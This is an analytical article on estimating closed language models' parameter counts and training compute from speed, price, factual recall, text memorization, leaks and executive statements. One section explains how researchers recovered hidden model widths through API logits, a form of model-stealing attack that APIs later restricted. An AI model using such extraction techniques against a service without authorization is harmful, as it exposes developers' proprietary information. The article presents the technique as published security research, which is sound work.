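Eight H200 chips have a combined memory bandwidth of 38.4 trillion bytes a second. If a model has 280 billion active parameters and stores each in 8 bits, or one byte, the chips must read 280 billion bytes for each token. They can therefore generate at most 38.4 × 10^12 ÷ (280 × 10^9), or about 137 tokens a second. Storing each parameter in 4 bits halves the amount to read and doubles the maximum to about 274.

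Outsiders use the formula in reverse. If they measure 137 tokens a second and assume eight H200s, they can calculate that the model has at most 280 billion active parameters at 8 bits or 560 billion at 4 bits, but they cannot see which format the company uses. The true size is probably well below the limit, because the chips also spend time exchanging results and reading stored data about the conversation. If the system reaches half its theoretical speed, the same measurement implies 140 billion active parameters at 8 bits.

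### Why one speed fits many sizes

Running a large model for one user at a time would be expensive. At $3 an hour for each chip, the eight H200s cost $24 an hour and generate about 494,000 tokens at 137 a second, which comes to $49 per million. Companies avoid this by batching, which means processing many users' requests together so that the chips read each parameter once and use it for everyone in the batch. If the same server handled 64 users at 100 tokens a second each, it would generate 23 million tokens an hour for about $1 per million.

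In this example the company has cut its costs almost 50-fold while reducing each user's speed by about a quarter. A larger batch would save more money, but every user's conversation adds data for the chips to read, and eventually the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. The company can choose a large batch to keep costs low or a small one to keep answers fast. A slow model may therefore be large, or it may be small and served in large batches.

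Batching also changes which parameter count limits speed in a mixture-of-experts model. For one user, the chips read only the active parameters. In a large batch, different tokens go to different experts, so the chips may have to read nearly all the parameters. DeepSeek's larger V4 model has 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion. With the bandwidth of eight H200s and 8-bit parameters, the limit for each user is about 780 tokens a second if the chips read only the active parameters, but 24 if they read all of them. In practice, a provider would spread a model this large over more chips, which raises the combined bandwidth, so outsiders also have to guess how many chips are working on each request.

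Speculative decoding also makes speed an unreliable guide to a model's size. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together in a single pass. The large model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own. The chips read the large model's parameters once for the whole group, so if each pass yields two tokens on average, the speed roughly doubles. Done properly, this doesn't change the quality of the answers. The gain depends on how easily the small model can predict the text, so the same large model may write routine computer code faster than poetry.

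New chips have a similar effect. A chip with twice the bandwidth can run a model twice as large at the same speed. The table gives the largest number of active parameters a model could have at an observed speed of 137 tokens a second, assuming the chips read only active parameters and reach their theoretical limit.

| Chips and method | 8-bit parameters | 4-bit parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H200s, one token per pass | 280 billion | 560 billion |
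| Eight H200s, two tokens per pass | 560 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| Eight chips with twice the bandwidth, one token per pass | 560 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| Eight chips with twice the bandwidth, two tokens per pass | 1.1 trillion | 2.2 trillion |

The limits differ by a factor of eight, and none of the assumptions behind them is unusual.

The wait before an answer appears is a poor guide to how fast a model generates tokens, because it includes time in a queue and any hidden reasoning. When o3-pro came out, users on OpenAI's forum complained of waiting many minutes for replies to simple requests. One of them said the cause could be a queue, unseen checks before the task began, or a model that generated three tokens a second. To estimate a model's size, outsiders need to measure how fast tokens arrive after the visible answer starts, preferably across many requests at different times of day.

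### The estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Price and speed are more informative together than separately. A company can serve a large model cheaply if it accepts slow answers, or quickly if it accepts high costs, but doing both is much harder. In December 2024, Erdil used this tradeoff to estimate the sizes of the leading models at the time. The estimate relied on an internal Epoch AI model of inference costs, which gave the cheapest way to generate tokens at each speed on H200s for GPT-4 and several hypothetical scaled-down versions. Erdil assumed that each chip cost $3 an hour.

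| Model | Output speed (tokens per second) | Price per million output tokens | Total parameters, as Erdil estimated or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 | 1.8 trillion |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 55 at most | $30 | not given |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100 to 150 | $10 | about 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 | about 400 billion |

A model as large as GPT-4 could not comfortably exceed 100 tokens a second on this hardware. Allowing for a markup, Erdil judged that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o. Anthropic might just have broken even at that speed and price with a model as large as GPT-4, if its setup was very well optimized. Since Anthropic presumably charged well above cost, Erdil concluded that Sonnet was considerably smaller and guessed 400 billion parameters.

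Sonnet's speed also held up well with 100,000 tokens of context, which Erdil took into account when choosing the figure. With a longer context, the chips must read more data for each token. In a large model this extra data is small compared with the parameters, so a steady speed is some evidence of size. But an attention design that compresses the stored context, like the one DeepSeek later described for V4, would also keep a smaller model's speed steady.

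Erdil's stated margin for GPT-4o, a factor of two, gives a range of 100 billion to 400 billion parameters. The upper end equals the central guess for Sonnet, so the estimates are weak evidence about which model was larger. Both also assume that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI never confirmed. If GPT-4 was smaller, the estimate for GPT-4o, about an eighth of that figure, would fall too. The method also imagines smaller models as versions of GPT-4, so it could be inaccurate if GPT-4o had a different proportion of active parameters.

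There was better support for the broader conclusion that leading models had become much smaller than GPT-4. Two open-weight models, Mistral Large 2 with 123 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, scored better overall than the original GPT-4. Developers had evidently learned to get that level of ability from a far smaller model, and the closed labs had a commercial reason to do the same. OpenAI's price fell from $60 to $10, and speed at least nearly doubled since GPT-4 Turbo, as one would expect if OpenAI had also moved to a smaller model. The price alone would have been poor evidence, as the o3 price cut shows.

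These estimates require more guesses in 2026 than they did in 2024, when Erdil could assume that H200s were a fair approximation of the hardware. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 Google-designed TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with double the combined computing power of the previous quarter's shipments because newer versions are more powerful. An outsider who times a closed model today may not know which company's chips produced the answer or which generation they were. Alan D. Thompson's table of model sizes, which continues into 2026, has the same margin of error that Erdil gave for GPT-4o, a factor of two either way.

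### From size to training efficiency

Even an exact parameter count would leave the training compute unknown. Meta's Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B are almost the same size, and a company could serve them at about the same speed and cost. But Meta trained the first on 2 trillion tokens and the second on about 15 trillion. By the 6 × N × D formula, training took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 2 and 6.3 × 10^24 for Llama 3, a 7.5-fold difference. If both had been closed models, an outsider who knew only their prices and speeds would have attributed Llama 3's better scores to better methods, when much of the improvement came from more training compute.

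Erdil's explanation of why models shrank includes other uses of compute that the size of the finished model does not reflect. Erdil thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models, which also took compute to train. Labs also used compute to generate synthetic training text. A developer can keep the number of parameters and training tokens fixed while using far more compute to produce each token, and the formula does not count that extra compute.

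A small model that reasons at length may match a larger one that answers at once. Someone who compares two labs by model size and benchmark score, without counting the tokens each model wrote, will therefore mistake longer reasoning for better training. Gundlach and colleagues found that frontier scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast once they held the cost of running the benchmark fixed. Across the three benchmarks, the cost of running the best available model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as any given score became cheaper to reach.

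Using Erdil's estimate to calculate GPT-4o's training compute multiplies the uncertainties. If the model has between 100 billion and 400 billion total parameters, between an eighth and all of them are active, and OpenAI trained it on between 10 trillion and 30 trillion tokens, its training compute could be anywhere from 7.5 × 10^23 to 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This 96-fold range is wider than the largest developer effect that Mertens and colleagues found. Better evidence of the parameter count, such as a model's answers to questions about obscure facts, would narrow the range by a factor of four if it settled the total count and by a factor of 32 if it settled the active count. The token count would still leave a factor of three, before counting any compute used for a teacher model or reinforcement learning.

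## What a model's answers reveal about its size

Outsiders can also estimate a closed model's size from what it writes, without guessing which chips it runs on or what markup its developer charges. They can count how many obscure facts it recalls, or measure how accurately it continues famous books. If an API reveals the probabilities behind each word, they can work out one of the network's dimensions from a mathematical limit on those probabilities.

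### Obscure facts

A model can calculate a sum it has never seen, but to give the year a provincial museum opened, it must have stored that year in its parameters during training or make a lucky guess. Experiments suggest that a model can store about 2 to 4 bits of such knowledge per parameter, so larger models have room for more facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) used this relationship to estimate the sizes of 97 closed models.

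Li's test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. A question in the first tier asks for the capital of Norway, one in the third asks when Hunan Normal University was founded, and one in the seventh asks which country contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill (Canada). About a quarter of the questions name a computer scientist and ask for that person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Another model grades the answers. In the current version of the study, the score is the average share of correct answers across the tiers, and a wrong answer counts the same as a refusal.

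The 1,400 answers would fit into several thousand parameters, so theory alone says almost nothing about the size of a model that knows them all. The estimates depend on calibration instead. Li gave the test to 93 open-weight models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line to their scores:

A = 0.159 × log10(N) + 0.242

Here A is the score as a fraction and N is the total number of parameters in billions. A tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li uses the equation in reverse:

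N = 10^((A − 0.242) / 0.159)

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 77.2%, so N = 10^3.33, or about 2.2 trillion parameters.

Size explains 91% of the variation in the open-weight models' scores (an R² of 0.91). Li also removed each model in turn, fitted the line to the other 92 and estimated the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the estimates were within a factor of 3 of the true size. The 90% prediction interval, which should contain the true size of nine new models in ten, extends from the estimate divided by 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by 3.2. For GPT-4.1, the interval is 677 billion to 6.9 trillion parameters.

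A high score on obscure facts is better evidence of a model's size than a high score in science or mathematics, because developers keep finding ways to raise scores on ordinary benchmarks without making models larger. Li estimates that GPQA Diamond scores rose by about 2 percentage points a month among open-weight models of a given size. Scores on Li's own test of obscure facts rose by 0.13 points a month, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

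For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted the scores better than the active parameter count did, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This makes sense if training spreads facts across all the experts, since different questions can activate different experts.

### Refusals and other distortions

Because a tenfold increase in size raises the score by only 15.9 points, a modest change in score has a large effect on the estimated size. If a developer trains a model to say "I don't know" more readily and its score drops by 10 points, the estimate falls by a factor of 10^(10/15.9), or about 4.3, even though the number of parameters hasn't changed.

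Real models show even larger drops. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the fifth tier, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. Taken literally, the 21.5-point drop would mean that Anthropic had made the model about 22 times smaller.

Refusals probably also explain an odd sequence in Anthropic's Opus line:

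| Model | Score without reasoning | Estimated total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 892 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 538 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion |

Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals and treats the later figures as lower bounds. When Li subtracted two points for every wrong answer, which favours refusing over guessing, the estimate for Opus 4.7 rose from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion. However, Anthropic may also have released smaller models under the same name, and the scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

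Letting a model reason before it answers can also distort the estimate. Reasoning added only 2.3 points on average across 30 models, but it added 17.3 points for DeepSeek's larger V4 model. By Li's formula, that model looks 12 times larger when it reasons, although it has 1.6 trillion parameters in both cases.

Some models score far higher or lower than their size would suggest. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 scored like models about four times as large, perhaps because Meta trained that generation on so much text. Nvidia's Nemotron 70B, a further-trained version of Llama 3.1, scored like a model seven times its size. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters but scored like a model with 18 billion.

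### The dispute over scoring

The first version of Li's study, which circulated widely on Twitter in spring 2026, put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC reran the code in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) and found an error that inflated the estimate. That version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so small models that guessed wildly should have had negative scores on the hardest tiers. The code replaced those negative scores with zero, although Li had written that it did not. This raised the small models' scores and flattened the fitted line, so the same lead in score corresponded to a larger lead in size.

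Sturb and LawrenceC removed this rule, along with 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. They then estimated that GPT-5.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They offered this estimate only to show how much the result depends on choices about method, not as the true size. Li replied that an AI agent had generated the study in about four days, without review, and that for now the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

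Li's revised version, from July 2026, drops the penalty for wrong answers, so the disputed rule no longer matters. It puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Other scoring rules in the same version give central estimates between 1 and 4.9 trillion. Li prefers the no-penalty rule because it has no settings that someone could tune to get a desired answer. That is a good reason to use it, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate, and a small penalty fits the open-weight models slightly better.

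Another weakness of the estimates for the largest closed models is that Li has only two calibration points above 1 trillion parameters, the larger of which is 1.6 trillion. Nobody has tested whether the line stays straight at 4.7 trillion.

The finding that factual recall at a given size has not improved over time is better supported, since it held up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC ran. They were less convinced that total parameter count predicts knowledge much better than active parameter count. Part of the difference in predictive power comes from the narrow range of active counts in the sample. In the first version, size estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.49 using total counts and 1.69 using active counts.

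### Famous books

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests models on 37 famous texts, including *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Given a fragment of 4 to 24 words, a model has to supply the next word. The test needs no grader, and models are unlikely to refuse it. Nikolić assumes that every large training set contains these texts, often many times, and that differences in accuracy therefore mostly reflect the size of the model.

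Some evidence supports the assumption. Models from different developers largely agree on which famous texts are easy, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. The correlation is only 0.43 on obscure recent texts, but Nikolić used just four of them, too few for a stable figure.

The full test takes 123,000 prompts per model and produces 444 measures of accuracy. Nikolić combines them into one index, z, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that varies most from model to model. On 19 dense open-weight models, which use all their parameters for every token, the index is related to the parameter count in billions by

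N ≈ 41 × e^(0.62 × z)

The fit has an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every estimate came within a factor of two of the true size.

A closed model may be a mixture of experts, for which this formula can be far off, so Nikolić calculates only a lower bound on its size. The bound is either half the formula's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the closed model beats by a statistically significant margin, whichever is higher.

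Nikolić tested the procedure on 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models. None of the lower bounds exceeded the model's true size, but many were very loose. The bound for WizardLM-2 8x22B was 86% of its true size. For Xiaomi's MiMo v2 Pro, which has a trillion parameters, the bound was 111 billion, or 11%. The median bound was about 31% of true size.

The method gave a valid bound for all 16 models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the method failed for one model in six, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures among 16. The method also needs the safety margin it gets from halving the formula's estimate. Nikolić argues that a mixture of experts can't perform better than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, yet the formula gave 302 billion for WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion, so the bound would have been invalid without the halving.

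### Two methods, three models

| Model | Li's central estimate | Li's 90% range | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 677 billion to 6.9 trillion | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 334 billion to 3.4 trillion | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion | 503 billion to 5.1 trillion | 433 billion |

Li's central estimates are about 20 times Nikolić's lower bound for GPT-4.1, 10 times for GPT-5.4 and 4 times for Opus 4.6. The figures are compatible, because a model with 2 trillion parameters also has at least 111 billion. Nikolić's bounds are low partly by design, since they include the halving and depend on which dense models were available for comparison. The largest of these has 405 billion parameters, so even a model that beats it can't be given a higher bound than that.

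Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how Li and Nikolić treat mixture-of-experts models. Li's calibration includes 41 of them and counts all their parameters. Nikolić calibrates only on dense models, so a mixture-of-experts model looks smaller if its skill at completing sentences depends partly on how many parameters it uses for each token.

If the closed models are mixtures of experts, and Nikolić's bounds are 11% to 86% of their true sizes, as they were for the open-weight ones, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 would each have about 130 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Opus 4.6 would have about 500 billion to 3.9 trillion. All three ranges overlap with Li's, but for GPT-4.1 the overlap is only about 700 billion to 1 trillion, well below Li's central estimate. These ranges are only illustrative, because 16 models are too few to show how loose the bounds can be, and Nikolić warns that no fixed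 multiplier converts a bound into a size.

The methods also rank the models differently. Li's central estimate is highest for GPT-4.1, while Nikolić's bound is highest for Opus 4.6. The two models differ in how often they guess. When GPT-4.1 fails a question in the three hardest tiers, it gives a wrong answer rather than refusing 98 to 99% of the time, compared with about 11% for Claude models. Some of GPT-4.1's guesses will be right, which raises its score, while Opus gets no credit for facts it stored but declined to state. When Li subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the estimate for GPT-4.1 fell from 2.2 to 1.2 trillion parameters. Reasoning may add to the difference, because Li's figure for Opus 4.6 was measured with reasoning on and Nikolić's with it off.

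Nikolić's test has its own weaknesses. A developer worried about copyright might train a model not to recite books, which would lower the test's bound on the model's size. Training a model heavily on code could do the same, because the model can lose some of what it learned earlier. Neither change would necessarily affect the model's memory for obscure facts.

For GPT-4o, Nikolić's bound is 111 billion parameters, Li's formula gives about 390 billion, and Erdil's estimate from price and speed is 200 billion. Li's margin of error is a factor of 3.2 either way, wider than Erdil's factor of 2, so factual recall does not replace Erdil's older method. Combining the two could still be worthwhile, since a wrong guess about hardware would affect Erdil's estimate but not Li's. If both margins are 90% ranges and the errors are independent, combining the estimates narrows the margin from a factor of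 2 to about 1.8.

### The width of the network

The third method can give an exact answer, but to a narrower question. Before a language model chooses a token, it produces a list of d numbers called the hidden state. The length of the list, d, is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The final layer multiplies this list by a large matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

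z = W × h

Here h is the hidden state, W is the matrix and z is the list of logits. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while d is a few thousand, so the 100,000 logits depend on only a few thousand independent numbers.

To see why this reveals d, suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers. Each prompt gives three logits, which are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. The points for all prompts lie on the same plane, because two numbers can only describe two dimensions. Someone who saw enough points could tell that d is 2 without seeing the hidden state.

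The same holds for a full-size model. If Q is a matrix whose columns are the logits for many prompts, then Q = W × H, where the columns of H are the hidden states, each with d entries. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, and a product can't have a higher rank than either of its factors. The rank of Q is therefore at most d. As the number of prompts grows, the rank rises until it reaches d and then stops.

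Two groups published this idea in March 2024, when some APIs still revealed enough about the probabilities for it to work. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, two older models whose widths OpenAI had never confirmed, and also recovered the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed all five figures were exactly right but asked the researchers not to publish those for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo had a width of about 4,096.

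Models with the same width can differ greatly in size. Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8x7B and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B all have a width of 4,096, but 8 billion, 47 billion and 235 billion parameters respectively. To estimate size from width, outsiders also need to know how many layers a model has and how many experts each layer contains. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nikolić's lower bound is 9 billion parameters, while Li's formula gives about 245 billion based on the model's score of 62.2%. A width of 4,096 is compatible with either figure.

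OpenAI and Google responded to Carlini and colleagues' work by changing their APIs to prevent this kind of inference or make it more expensive. Most commercial APIs now reveal at most the probability of the token the model chose. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much outsiders can still learn under these restrictions. Its method, NightVision, applies the same rank principle to the few probabilities still visible and uses response times to estimate the number of layers.

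Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open-weight models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. Its width estimates were off by 23% on average, with 4 exactly right and 12 within 10%. For models above 3 billion parameters, its estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53% on average when it was given the true width. When it used its own width estimate, the average error in total size was about 65%.

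These results are weak evidence about the leading closed models. DeepSeek's larger V4 model is more than 50 times the size of the largest model in the test. The researchers also ran the models on their own systems. A commercial service's response times depend on unknown chips and software, which is also a problem for estimates from speed. NightVision is also expensive. It typically needs about 400 billion tokens for each model, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. Carlini and colleagues had recovered the entire final layer of ada and babbage for less than $20.

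### Shared mistakes

Wrong answers can suggest whether two models have a common ancestor. Two unrelated models may both give the right founding year for a museum because both learned it, but they are unlikely to give the same wrong year. Li used the 400 questions in the fifth and sixth tiers to calculate how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so 56% of the time, as one would expect if OpenAI ran the same network with different settings. The median for pairs of models from different companies was zero.

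Li interprets a match rate of 30% or more as a sign that two models share the same parameters, and a rate of 10 to 30% as a sign of further training on a shared base. A lower rate suggests a new training run or a heavily changed base. This scheme fits Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, for which there is independent evidence. They matched on eight of the nine questions that both got wrong (89%), and Anthropic describes 4.1 as a post-training update. But the match rate was below 10% for every step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and for the steps from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 and from 4.6 to 4.7.

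If Li is right, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly trained new models for what looked like minor updates. Someone who assumes that GPT-5.1 is GPT-5 with some extra post-training would then overestimate how efficiently OpenAI improved the model, because they would leave out the compute for a whole pre-training run.

The samples are very small, however. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both got the answer wrong on only 15 questions, and none of their wrong answers matched. Even if their true match rate were 18%, well within the range for a shared base, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no matches. A new training run is the more likely explanation, but the test doesn't establish that, or show whether Anthropic changed the model's size between the two versions.

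Matches between companies are harder to interpret. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answers as GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and models from Mistral and Alibaba 36 to 50% of the time, which suggests that Baidu trained it on text from several other models, though two models can also learn the same mistake from the same web page. Li compared about 14,000 pairs of models from different companies, so a few high match rates could arise by chance. Sturb and LawrenceC also say that Li's grading favoured Claude's habit of citing evidence. This bias affects comparisons between companies more than those within one, because models from the same company tend to answer in a similar style.

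A simpler test of ancestry compares how many tokens two APIs count in the same prompts, since related models often split text the same way. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) reports that this test worked perfectly on the cases used to develop it. On new cases, it gave a usable measurement only half the time, and when it did, it detected only half of the related pairs. A match is good evidence that two services process text the same way, but developers can share a tokenizer without sharing a model.

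### What a similar size implies

Two models with similar sizes and very different abilities are the most interesting case for anyone looking for hidden efficiency gains. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 may be such a pair. GPT-5.4 is newer and much more capable, but Nikolić's lower bound on size is the same for both. Nikolić suggests that OpenAI has kept its models at about the same size and improved them through better algorithms, better data or longer reasoning.

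The identical bounds are weak evidence for this. Both are 111 billion parameters because the largest dense model that either model clearly beat was Cohere's Command A, which is that size. Four of the open-weight mixture-of-experts models have the same bound, though their true sizes range from 397 billion to 1 trillion. Li's estimates give the idea some support, since the central figure for GPT-5.4 is half that for GPT-4.1, but the ranges overlap so much that either model could be larger.

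Google's models show the opposite pattern. Nikolić's bound rose from 104 billion parameters for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 405 billion for Gemini 3 Flash, so some of the newer model's advantage may come from its size. A change in architecture could also have raised the bound, for example if Google made more of the parameters active for each token.

Even proof that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have the same number of parameters would not show that OpenAI trains more efficiently than before, because OpenAI may have used much more compute to train the newer model. Size estimates based on price and speed also leave the training compute unknown.

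If outsiders could establish that the two models were similar in size and took similar amounts of compute to train, the newer model's greater ability would probably come from better methods or better data. The models' answers could not show which, because a better training algorithm or better examples written by paid experts could each produce a model that knows no more obscure facts than its predecessor but is much better at mathematics and programming.

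## Leaks, staff statements, court papers and company filings

Lab employees know the numbers that outsiders try to estimate from a model's prices, speed and answers, and some employees disclose them. Their credibility depends on what they stand to gain and what happens to them if they are wrong. An anonymous source can pass on gossip at no risk. An executive whose claim proves false is embarrassed, but executives also choose which facts to release. A witness who lies under oath commits a crime, and investors can sue a company that misleads them in a securities filing. Court papers and securities filings therefore carry the heaviest penalties for error, but lawyers also check them for anything a rival could use, so they tend to contain reliable financial information and almost nothing about methods.

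### The GPT-4 leak

In June 2023, three months after GPT-4 came out, the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that it consisted of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. Soumith Chintala, who helped create Meta's PyTorch software, said publicly that he had heard the same. In July, the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a more detailed account without naming its sources. According to the newsletter, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts, two of which handled each token, so about 280 billion parameters were active at a time. The newsletter also claimed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats, using about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at roughly a third of their peak speed.

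These figures are roughly consistent with one another. The parameters and tokens give 6 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13), or 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An A100 performs 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second at peak, so 25,000 of them running for 95 days at a third of that speed give 2.1 × 10^25. Garbled figures would probably not agree so closely. But anyone who knows the formula can calculate one figure from the others, so the agreement doesn't show that all of them came from OpenAI. Hotz and SemiAnalysis also disagreed about the number of experts.

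Nvidia seemed to confirm the total in March 2024. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said at the company's annual conference that OpenAI's most advanced model had about 1.8 trillion parameters, and his slides used a model labelled "GPT-MoE-1.8T" to advertise new chips. He said that training such a model would take 8,000 H100-generation chips about 90 days. At 30 to 50% of peak throughput, that is 1.9 × 10^25 to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the leaked compute figure. Nvidia sold OpenAI its chips and may well have known the model's real size. But it also needed a realistic example for a sales presentation, and it could have used the leaked numbers, which had been public for eight months.

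OpenAI has never confirmed any of this. Its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, are mixtures of experts, so the company does use the design, but that doesn't prove it did so in 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, while SemiAnalysis estimated that the final training run cost about $63 million. Both figures could be right if Altman's included experiments and failed runs.

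Other estimates nevertheless rely on the leak, including Erdil's of GPT-4o's size and Epoch AI's of GPT-4's training compute. If the leak was wrong, these estimates are wrong too, so their agreement with one another is not evidence that the leak was right.

The leak contained more about scale than about secret methods. Google had published a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters in 2021, so rivals already knew the design. Those who believed the reports learned that OpenAI had made the design work well enough to build its best product on it.

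### Numbers that only looked like slips

An accidental disclosure is attractive evidence because whoever makes it isn't trying to persuade anyone. In October 2023, Microsoft researchers posted a paper on CodeFusion, a small model for writing code, with a table that listed GPT-3.5 Turbo as having 20 billion parameters. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and ran OpenAI's models on its own servers, so many readers thought an insider had revealed the figure by mistake. The figure also seemed plausible because OpenAI had priced GPT-3.5 Turbo at a tenth of what it charged for the model's predecessor.

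The researchers soon withdrew the paper. They said they had no direct knowledge of the model's size and had taken the number from a Forbes article that they forgot to cite. Forbes had published the article in February, eight months before the paper, which makes their explanation more likely, although a company that had leaked a real secret would have had a reason to say the same thing.

Later evidence hasn't settled the matter, since 20 billion is above Nikolić's lower bound for GPT-3.5 Turbo but far below the size Li's formula gives.

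In December 2024, researchers from Microsoft and the University of Washington published a medical benchmark called MEDEC. Their paper listed about 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 175 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers labelled these figures as estimates, but some coverage treated them as a leak. The GPT-4o figure matches the one Erdil had published two weeks earlier, while the Sonnet figure is less than half of his. The two GPT-4o figures may come from the same guess, in which case the paper doesn't independently support Erdil's estimate.

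In March 2026 Anthropic mistakenly published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The code, about half a million lines long, showed how the tool instructs and manages the model but contained almost nothing about how Anthropic trains it. A single packaging error can expose product software because companies distribute it to customers' computers, but they have no reason to distribute training code.

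### From Q* to o1

On November 22, 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman, Reuters reported that staff researchers had written to the board about a discovery they considered potentially dangerous. Its unnamed sources linked the letter to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could solve math problems at a schoolchild's level. Reuters had not seen the letter, and The Verge quoted a source who said the board never received one. When asked about Q* a week later, Altman came close to admitting that the project existed by declining to comment on what he called an "unfortunate leak".

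In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on reasoning in a project called Strawberry, formerly called Q*. OpenAI released o1 that September and said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model's chain of reasoning. It said results improved both with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning before each answer.

The 2023 reports were therefore right that OpenAI had something new in mathematical reasoning, about ten months before it had a product to show. The claims that the discovery threatened humanity and that the letter played a part in Altman's dismissal remain unsupported. The reports also contained little information about the method. Many outsiders inferred from the name that OpenAI had combined Q-learning, a classic form of reinforcement learning, with A*, an algorithm for searching among possible paths, but OpenAI's account of o1 describes no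 such search.

Even a vague report can help a rival decide which experiments to use its compute on. It is much less useful to an outsider trying to measure efficiency, who would need to know how much training the new method took and how much it replaced.

### What chief executives say

Amodei's January 2025 essay on DeepSeek is unusually specific for a statement by the head of a closed lab. DeepSeek had alarmed investors with a strong model whose final training run, it said, cost under $6 million. Amodei argued that this was roughly in line with the ordinary rate of progress. He calls an innovation a 2× "compute multiplier" if it lets a lab spend $5 million on a result that would otherwise cost $10 million. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes his description of the multipliers that labs find: often about 1.2×, sometimes about 2× and very occasionally about 10×. His team had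 estimated in 2020 that such gains came to 1.68× a year, and he guessed that the rate was now about 4×. Eight 1.2× multipliers a year, or two 2× ones, would be enough to produce that rate.

Byrnes finds the total hard to believe. Seven years of fourfold annual gains would make today's methods about 16,000 times as efficient, and even if the rate was lower at first, Byrnes thinks Amodei's account implies at least 3,000 times. Byrnes credits core algorithms since the Transformer with a tenfold gain at most. Better data and methods for handling long texts could explain some of the difference. So could double counting, for example if engineers get credit for a 1.3-fold saving that depends on a new chip's ability to calculate with shorter numbers. Byrnes has never trained a language model and admits to some discomfort at correcting Amodei.

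A high estimate also supported Amodei's policy position. He wanted the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and many people had taken DeepSeek's low costs as proof that the restrictions had failed. He described DeepSeek's model as close to American models that were seven to ten months older. At 4× a year, matching a ten-month-old model should take about a third of the original compute, so DeepSeek's saving would look fairly normal. At 1.68× a year, it should take about two-thirds, and DeepSeek's saving would look exceptional. Amodei's interest doesn't make his guess wrong, and Ho's best guess of 10× is higher still. But it would be a mistake to treat the 4× as a measurement that Anthropic made and chose to release.

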